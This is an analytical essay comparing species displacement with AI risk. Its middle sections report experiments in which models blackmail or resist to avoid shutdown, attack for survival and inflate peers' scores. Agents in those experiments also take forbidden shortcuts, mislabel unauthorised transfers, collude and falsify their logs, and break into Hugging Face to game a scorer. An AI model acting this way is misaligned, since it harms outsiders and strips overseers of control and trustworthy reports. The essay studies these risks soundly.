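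The people who ran the power stations gained nothing from the animal's death, and most had never heard of it. Saving it would have been easy, because keeping a few dozen rodents in cages takes almost none of a rich country's resources. Australians were not entirely indifferent to the species either. After the government listed it as extinct, a campaigner told the BBC that "it was our little brown rat and it was our responsibility". Yet nobody moved the animals in time. This is a problem for the hope that an AI with vast resources would spare people if it cared about them slightly, because slight concern may never lead to action. However, a superintelligent machine would probably be less likely than a government department to neglect something it cared about, and it would be much less likely to overlook eight billion people than fifty rodents.

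### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals were a much closer match for modern humans. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. Researchers have tried to explain the disappearance using models with and without an advantage for modern humans.

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adapts ecologists' equations for competition between species so that each species' carrying capacity depends on its level of culture, such as the number and quality of its tools. Larger populations invent more, and better tools support larger populations. Either species could therefore settle at a large population with a high level of culture or a small population with a low one, even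 if both were equally intelligent.

In an example with invented numbers, the land can support 100 bands of hunter-gatherers with simple tools or 200 with advanced ones. A modern human band uses 60% as much of the resources Neanderthals need as a Neanderthal band does, and the same is true in reverse. If only the modern humans have advanced tools, their 200 bands use as much of those resources as 120 Neanderthal bands would. The land can support only 100 Neanderthal bands with simple tools, so the Neanderthals die out. If both species have advanced tools, there is room for 125 bands of each.

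A small group of newcomers could therefore replace a larger resident population if its cultural lead was big enough. Gilpin and colleagues found this more likely when populations grow faster than cultures change, presumably because the newcomers can then multiply before they lose their skills. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to bands spreading across a landscape. In this version, the two species could coexist for a long time unless their needs overlapped almost completely.

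These models do not show that the replacement was peaceful, because the same coefficient could represent both eating the Neanderthals' food and killing them. In Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), Feldman says there was presumably a lot of violence, since a hand axe can also be a weapon.

A year later, Feldman helped to show that modern humans may not have needed an advantage. The simulation in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) gives Europe room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes its place. Occasionally the replacement comes from Africa. Neither species has an advantage, and they do not interbreed.

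The number of Neanderthal bands then drifts up and down by chance. Migrants from Africa can replace modern humans who die out in Europe, but nobody can replace the Neanderthals. If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals are certain to die out eventually, however rare the migrants are. They usually lose even when bands migrate both ways. When Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe and equal numbers of migrants went in each direction, the Neanderthals won only about 10% of the time.

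Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, reply that one-way migration may itself reflect an advantage, because something must explain why one species could move into the other's territory but not the reverse. They also think chance is too slow. Their model places 50 bands of each species in a row, so that one species can replace the other only where they meet. For chance alone to complete the replacement in 10,000 years, the average band would have to die out after about four years. If modern humans won 55% of the contests at the border, bands could last about 20 years. Shultz and colleagues add that modern humans also replaced the Denisovans and archaic humans in Africa, and that chance would favour modern humans all three times with a probability of only one in eight.

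The objection about speed depends on how many bands there were and how they were arranged. Kolodny and Feldman also tried a version of their model with neighbouring territories. If Europe held 100 bands, each territory typically changed hands 28 times over the 12,000 years of overlap that they assume, or about once every 430 years. If it held 500, each territory typically changed hands 694 times, or about once every 17 years. The slower rate seems plausible and the faster one much less so, but estimates of the Neanderthal population are too uncertain to settle which is closer to the truth.

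Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moving across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. According to the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which he directs, he could switch abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition on and off. Abrupt climate change contributed to the extinction in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but neither it nor interbreeding could account for the whole extinction. The simulation matched the evidence only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. The model does not specify the source of this advantage, which could equally have been cleverer hunting, resistance to disease or a higher birth rate.

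More recent work has not settled the matter. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, a preprint, reports that the arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely even without any advantage over Neanderthals, and that contact between groups did the most to keep each population stable. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that Neanderthal populations may have been small enough to die out without any competitors. Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped the habitats that suited each species and found that their preferences differed slightly, so competition for resources may not have been the main cause. They think modern humans played a larger part in western Europe than in the south-east.

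*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows how interbreeding could have made the Neanderthals disappear. In the model, small groups from a much larger modern human population keep joining Neanderthal communities, and after 10,000 to 30,000 years almost no Neanderthal genes remain. The Neanderthals would have disappeared as a species but left descendants. It is hard to imagine this happening between people and machines.

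The Neanderthals are weak evidence that greater intelligence leads to displacement, because researchers do not agree that modern humans were more intelligent or that intelligence decided the outcome. Kolodny and Feldman's model suggests a different danger. In the model, migrants from Africa replaced lost bands of modern humans. People could similarly replace lost machines using stored designs and software, but nobody could restore an extinct human species that way. If machines and people ever competed for a fixed number of places, this difference would favour the machines even if they were no better than people at anything.

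### Species that have done well

More than 25 billion chickens and about 1.5 billion cattle are alive at any time because people eat them. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627.

However, a useful species is safe only while nothing does its job better. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over most of their work. Horse numbers later recovered somewhat, largely because people enjoy riding. Farmers also drop breeds that produce less. According to IPBES figures in Rural 21, more than 9% of mammal breeds kept for food and farming had gone extinct by 2016. Usefulness can also endanger a species. Whalers seeking oil and meat left only about 450 humpbacks in the western South Atlantic by the 1950s. Countries later banned the hunting, and there are now about 25,000.

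House sparrows survive mostly because they cause people very little trouble. They nest in buildings and eat spilled grain, and a 2021 study by Callaghan and colleagues estimated that there are about 1.6 billion of them. People still harm them by accident. The number of house sparrows in the European Union and Britain has fallen by about 247 million since 1980, partly because changes in farming left the birds less to eat.

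Only 22 California condors remained in 1982, and after decades of captive breeding there are more than 500. Concern for the condors is the only good explanation for this effort, since the programme has cost tens of millions of dollars and the birds produce nothing that anyone sells. The southern white rhinoceros recovered from fewer than 100 animals around 1900 to more than 15,000 because of both concern and money, as landowners earn money from tourists and hunters. Wiens believes that such efforts help explain why extinctions have slowed, and SciTechDaily's *The sixth mass extinction might be a myth, new evidence shows* quotes him saying that spending money on conservation works.

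The condor is the best evidence here that a more intelligent species can choose to keep another one, even when this requires some sacrifice. But condors still die from eating lead bullets in the carcasses that hunters leave, so their keepers must continue testing and treating them. If an AI kept humans in a similar way, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but its future would depend entirely on the AI's continued interest.

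### How far the comparison with AI holds

People design and train AI systems, can test them before release and can refuse to build them. Rodents and condors had no such control over humans, who did not evolve to serve them. This difference suggests that the human record is too pessimistic as a guide to AI. If some humans came to care about condors without being trained to, a system trained to help people might care about people much more. How reassuring this is depends on whether training produces the goals developers intend, and on who chooses those goals. Some writers compare AI development to domestication, but breeders select for what they and their customers want, and AI developers who do the same may not select for what keeps the human species safe.

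Another difference is that humans need other living things. They would starve if they destroyed every crop, forest and pollinating insect, so they have selfish reasons to protect some of nature. A machine might need none of it, and could even prefer air without the oxygen and moisture that corrode metal, so the human record may be too optimistic a guide here. But a machine also would not need the third of the land that people use for food, and it could run in a desert or in orbit. While machines are few, their different needs probably make conflict less likely than it was between humans and wild animals. If they expanded until they wanted most of the planet's surface or energy, they would lack one of the main reasons to stop, because they would not need other living things.

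Unlike the melomys, people can also see what is happening to them, and they can pass laws, bargain, or cut off the power while they still control it. That should help against gradual side effects such as the loss of farmland, but it could also make people obstacles worth removing, like the thylacine.

Most species recorded as extinct lived on islands, whereas people live almost everywhere. A widespread species usually loses territory long before it disappears, so the record is better evidence that people would be displaced than that they would go extinct. A machine that altered the whole atmosphere would be an exception, because people would have no unaffected continent to retreat to.

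It is also hard to tell how much of the damage to blame on human intelligence. The brown tree snake reached Guam in cargo around the end of the Second World War and wiped out 10 of the island's 12 native species of forest bird. It could do this because it ate the birds and they had no defence against it, not because it was especially intelligent. Intelligence has let humans do similar harm in nearly every environment on Earth, but the harm came from taking land, water and prey. A very intelligent machine that used little of what people need would give them less cause for worry than a simpler one that spread across their farmland.

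## What experiments and incidents show about present AI systems

In most cases where humans harmed another species, they displaced it while pursuing some other goal. Researchers can test whether AI systems behave similarly by giving a model a task and a chance to finish it, or to stay switched on, by harming someone else. Most of these tests use language models. A language model only produces text, but a surrounding program can run some of that text as commands, which lets the model send emails, edit files or move money. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that a model's resistance to shutdown has no effect until that program executes the model's output.

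### Tests on older models

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves. But the scenario left them few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and models trained on a great deal of human fiction may recognise how such a story is likely to continue.

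Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a simulated world where every action used energy and an agent that ran out died. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but did not include an instruction to survive. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

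Masumori and Ikegami think these results show genuine survival instincts. When they added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%, which they take to mean that it had not treated the original version as a game. But the evidence is thin, because all the attack rates are multiples of one sixth. That suggests six trials for each model and condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. Masumori and Ikegami also say that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

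In another test, agents were told to collect treasure. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed an area of deadly poison, four models complied in only a third of trials. This could be self-preservation, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also stay out if it expected to die before reaching it. The three models that always went ahead advanced about seven steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison may have killed them before they arrived.

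*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tests models on 76 scenarios in which a model might, for example, evade shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted actions. Another model judged whether each answer showed reasoning towards such behaviour. Some of the scenarios come close to asking for it. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for its plan, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

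These studies all used models that are now well over a year old. The developers of those models have since released much more capable ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models would do the same things.

### Newer tests

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, think newer models could be worse because reinforcement learning could make their goals less human. Earlier language models learned mainly by imitating human text and do not seem to maximise anything. Newer reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics.

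*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson) tested part of this idea by running the 76 scenarios on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at 16 points in its training. After learning from worked examples, the model showed instrumental reasoning in 19 scenarios. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised this to 29, and early reinforcement learning to 35, but by the end of reinforcement learning it had fallen to 9. In a larger model from the same family, the number fell from 27 after the worked examples to 17 at the end.

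The early peak is less certain than the later fall. When a second model judged the same answers, it agreed with the first on only 55% of those at the peak, close to the roughly 50% expected by chance. The study also measured only what the model wrote, so the model may have stopped expressing such reasoning without losing the tendency. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power.

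A model's actions are better evidence than its written plans. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without approval. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in total. A program then checked the state of the computer to determine whether the model had taken the shortcut.

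The models took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The different versions show what made shortcuts more common:

| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
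| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

Models almost never took a shortcut that would not help them, even with permission, so usefulness clearly mattered. Leaving them no legitimate way to finish the task also made a large difference, but telling them that the task was critical made none. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later review confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first.

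Models usually did not take the shortcut, even when the official procedure was blocked. When the budget task could not be completed honestly, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and stopped, but GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. Some models also described their actions falsely. Gemini Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not think this proves deliberate deception.

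Of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% figure, 18 came from versions that allowed the shortcut, so the figure does not measure how often models disobeyed. It also depends heavily on how often the researchers blocked the official procedure. The researchers found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. The tests therefore support a limited form of instrumental convergence, in which some models break a rule when that is the only way to complete an ordinary task.

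### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the most widely discussed shutdown tests. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade asked thirteen models to solve maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still went on to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

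The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the team's similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used a stricter measure and counted anything other than immediately allowing the shutdown as a failure. The model passed in only 7% of 1,000 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 84% when it had. In the remaining 16%, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress.

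The team then told Gemini that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, and explained how to comply. It complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions removed all resistance from o3 and from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent test of whether o4-mini resists shutdown. With Palisade's original instructions, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% in Palisade's larger sample. With DeepMind's instructions, it never resisted. Zero cases in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

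Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the resistance, though perhaps not all of it. As *The Law of Stop* points out, Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, and developers generally train models to give these priority over a user's requests. If the models had resisted only because they were unsure which instruction took priority, putting the shutdown instruction there should have made them resist less.

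Thorstad also makes the fair point that nothing of value was at stake in the maths test, and that a model's willingness to keep doing sums is poor evidence that it would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. However, people writing instructions for a real system cannot foresee every conflict, and the DeepMind team accept that ambiguous instructions could lead an autonomous system to cause harm by accident.

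### A wish to survive or a wish to finish

A model that disables its off switch might be trying to stay in existence, or it might only be trying to complete its task. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, favours the second explanation, attributing such behaviour to the pursuit of goals by systems that have tools and some awareness of their situation. Watching the model resist cannot settle the matter, because both explanations predict resistance while the task is unfinished. They make different predictions in other situations:

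| Situation | A model that wants to finish its task | A model that wants to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is complete | Allows it | Resists |
| A replacement will do the task equally well | Accepts the replacement | Resists |
| The task succeeds only if the model shuts down | Shuts down | Keeps running |

The DeepMind team tested what happens when shutdown comes after the task. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run, without any special wording about priorities. This is the best evidence that the models resisted earlier because they were trying to finish the maths problems. It cannot rule out a weak preference for staying on, because the message asked the models to shut down, and their training to follow instructions could have outweighed such a preference.

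*Agentic Misalignment* includes a scenario in which emails said that the model would be replaced by a new one pursuing the same goal. Many models still resorted to blackmail. This is harder to explain as an attempt to achieve that goal, although a model might not have believed the emails, or might have been playing the role the story seemed to suggest.

A useful further test would be a task that succeeds only if the model shuts down. A researcher could tell a model that its results will be saved only after it switches itself off for good, and compare this with a version in which it switches off only temporarily. If the model switched itself off as readily in both versions, it would be hard to argue that it valued its own survival.

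*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old system with a better one, but reject the same replacement when it is the old system. Since the performance facts are the same in both cases, the inconsistency would suggest that the model is biased towards itself.

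Self-preservation may also be too narrow a label. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes three stages of misbehaviour. In the most advanced, models protect other models from shutdown, for instance by inflating their test scores, often without any explicit incentive. A model that does this gains no extra running time. Depending on the details, it might be applying human ideas about loyalty or trying to keep a useful partner.

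In the discussion of DeepMind's results, one reader objected that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths already shows instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions outweigh its reasons for resisting without removing them. One of the researchers replied that this form of convergence is narrow and tied to a particular task, so it is weak evidence that models try to preserve themselves in general.

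Both points seem right, and the length of the task determines how much it matters whether a model resists shutdown to finish its task or to survive. A model that resists only until it has solved ten problems will soon stop resisting. But if its task is to keep making scientific discoveries or to become ever more intelligent, the work never ends, and the goal of finishing it could lead to the same behaviour as a permanent goal of surviving.

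### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why the agents did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, to attempt tasks in a benchmark of hacking skills. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks made impossible by mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to get a passing score without solving them. About 700 later took part in the attack.

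METR judges that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked an outside company largely to find out how to get past this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place.

The agents attacked Hugging Face deliberately because they thought it had information that would help them pass. There is no sign that they bore the company any ill will, but the harm to it did not stop them. METR describes agents that joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Thorstad's conversations with GPT-4o suggested that a language model understands the unstated limits on a request, but the Hugging Face case shows that a system may recognise such a limit and cross it anyway.

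The attack is poor evidence of a drive to survive. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the rest of the group. An agent that cared only about its own success would have left those experiments to others, although failing a task is not the same as being deleted.

The attack is even weaker evidence of a wish to displace anyone. The agents wanted a passing score on a test, which they could have got without any person losing land, work or control over the future. The attack does support one step in the argument about indifferent systems, namely that some agents will harm outsiders when they expect this to help them reach even a trivial goal.

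It also shows that such agents may try to hide what they have done. Many researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. If agents became better at this, people could lose much of their ability to notice a problem and intervene.

The investigation has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so many long transcripts to read that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential details from the published report, although METR says this removed almost nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

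In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler view, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. These views are compatible, because pursuing a task in this way can make a system dangerous.

Nobody yet knows how far the agents would have gone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should establish after such an incident whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them to behave this way. If rewards for passing tests taught the agents to value a pass above almost everything else, developers may be able to change the rewards. If the behaviour comes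 from being persistent and capable in general, it will be much harder to remove without making the agents less useful.

### The developers' own assessments

Developers' published risk assessments of their models are much more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. It adds that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

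Anthropic is rating its own products and has a commercial interest in releasing them. It also knows far more about the models than outsiders do and has published unflattering results, such as the blackmail test. The ratings deserve some weight, but they are not independent evidence.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes more specific objections to the assessment of an earlier model. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it was no more capable than a model already assessed, so any mistake in that model's assessment would carry over. The paper also argues that the models which helped to judge Opus 4.8 were very similar to it and might share its blind spots. It concludes that Anthropic expresses more confidence than its methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

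Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that such a rating can depend on a model's weaknesses. Anthropic argues that the model has no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts, and that it could not have undermined the assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. The second argument is reasonable for a model with this weakness, but it will stop working as models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

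Outside tests can check some of these claims. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in the 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, which fits Anthropic's description of the model. If the runs were independent, the true rate at which it takes shortcuts on those tasks is probably below 2%. The test used only seven short office tasks, so it cannot show what the model would do over several weeks with much more power.

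### Whether the models knew it was a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it described it as a test.

But suspicion of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to allow the shutdown after the DeepMind team had told it to, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A model that treats a test as a puzzle may disable an off switch because that looks like the solution. Researchers therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour would always be worse, or always better.

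Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by making their tasks look like ordinary work. They found only 11 clear cases of a model mentioning a possible test in 1,680 runs, and the model took the shortcut in one of these. But a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

The Hugging Face attack partly avoids this difficulty. The agents knew they were taking a test, but they actually broke into a real company's systems. The attack is good evidence that agents can cause harm outside a test, though one incident is not enough to estimate how often they would.

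### The distance to displacing a species

Sienicki and Sienicki list conditions under which an autonomous AI system could cause an existential catastrophe, including capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The Hugging Face agents met each of these conditions to some degree. They worked for days without human direction, reached systems they should not have reached, and divided the work among hundreds of agents. But they spent much of their effort on a check that did not exist, and they depended throughout on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off.

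To displace humanity, a system would have to take and keep things that billions of people need, while those people tried to stop it. None of these experiments gave a model the chance to do anything like that. A model that moves 500 credits between budgets might still refuse to take a city's water supply because the harm is so much greater, but a test with credits cannot show whether it would.

Low rates of misbehaviour are also less comforting when many copies of a model are running. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, ten million runs a day will produce 10,000 failures. Most would probably be minor and unconnected. The Hugging Face agents caused serious trouble because they found one another and worked together, which testing one model at a time would miss.

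Most of these experiments test for disobedience, but a species can also be displaced by work that somebody ordered. A model that never resisted shutdown or broke a rule could still help a company cover farmland with data centres if the company asked it to.

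## How competition between developers selects for intelligence

Training a better model than a rival's usually takes more computing power, so a company may cover farmland with data centres only because a rival is doing the same. The firms that buy these models also compete with one another, as do states that want the models for their armies. People could lose land, work and political influence through a long series of such decisions, even if no AI system had goals that conflicted with theirs.

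Competition favours intelligence most where a slightly better decision is worth a great deal, as in trading, weapons design or AI research itself. It does not always favour intelligence. For example, a firm that needs to sort invoices will buy the cheapest model that sorts them reliably.

### How people could lose their place

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. People influence these systems openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. If machines could do the work instead, both kinds of influence would weaken.

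People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Suppose a haulage company lets an AI plan its routes, then choose its suppliers, and eventually decide whom to hire. A competitor that has a person check every decision is slower and has higher costs, so it loses contracts until it also lets an AI decide or closes.

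Other pressures also favour machines over human workers. A company can copy a trained AI system, but a new human expert needs years of training. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but they have few equivalent obligations for machines. If young people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on the machines.

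As less money goes to workers, firms have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay prosperous, perhaps through state payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

States currently need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore much of their population. Replacing soldiers with automated weapons could also remove the chance that troops refuse to fire on a crowd.

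They make a similar argument about culture. An idea that ruined its believers used to lose its means of spreading. If AI systems wrote, passed on and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human believers.

These systems might not correct each other. For example, a government could tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then rely on the state for income as it stopped needing them. The companies earning the profits could also spend some of them lobbying against the tax. Any country that refused to automate could fall behind those that did.

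### Whether people would let it happen

One objection is that people own the machines, so even if wages fell to nothing, profits would go to shareholders, who would still want food and houses. Kulveit and colleagues answer with the writer Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners did not starve, so the example is better evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods.

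Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work anywhere, yet governments court their votes. A state can therefore keep serving people whose work it does not need, at least while other people run it. This gives citizens a reason to secure their political rights before they lose their economic importance, since those rights may be much harder to win afterwards.

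Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their account, each change makes the next more likely, and he finds no feedback that slows the process. He thinks they treat technology as if it developed by itself and people merely adjusted to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of an open door, in which inventors open it but people still decide whether to go through.

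Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may strike, vote for bans or block construction long before any machine replaces them.

Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Residents have slowed expansion in particular places, although a company that loses one site may build on another.

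The criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They discuss requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule the more it costs them. Jedlička is right that this outcome is not certain. However, conflict could also speed up automation if a government that feared a rival or its own citizens rushed to build automated weapons and surveillance.

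The step from disempowerment to extinction needs more support. Kulveit and colleagues say that extinction is plausible because a good life for everyone takes a large share of the world's resources. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. This is a personal estimate, and the disempowerment they describe could stop well short of extinction.

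### Natural selection among AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues' argument works even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, adds that competition would also change what AI systems are like. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
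2. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes or living things. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Early browsers differed, each version resembled the last, and users abandoned Internet Explorer for better rivals. Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, since developers make many different models, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells.

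Differences in growth rates could change a market without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that firms whose AI acts without human checks start with 10% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while more cautious firms grow by 5%. The unchecked firms will have half the market after about 47 years. If they grow by 30% a year instead, they will reach half in about ten years. If both groups grow at the same rate, perhaps because fines cancel out the advantage, their shares will not change.

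Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. A cuckoo, for example, lays its egg in another bird's nest without malice. An AI system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second will sometimes make more money, so more firms will want it. He also expects AI systems to start developing their successors, which could produce many generations in a short time and leave people with little say in the result.

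This claim is more modest than Land's because it does not require the surviving systems to value intelligence for its own sake. But we cannot tell from the three conditions which traits will spread. Wheat, for example, meets all three, and farmers have used selection to make it easier to harvest.

### Whether AI development is more like domestication

Boudry and Friederich develop this reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that such processes can be more or less Darwinian. Wild animals inherit traits from their parents, with mostly small and undirected changes, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole parts of a design at once and can partly predict the effects. Most importantly, people decide which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich compare this to animal breeding, where the breeder can select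 for obedience and against aggression.

They also deny that a ruthless market has to produce ruthless machines, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, but one whose planes kept crashing would soon lose its passengers. This pressure to be safe works well when customers suffer the harm and can see what caused it. It works less well when the harm falls on other people, as pollution often does, so an AI that helped its owner by cheating outsiders might sell very well.

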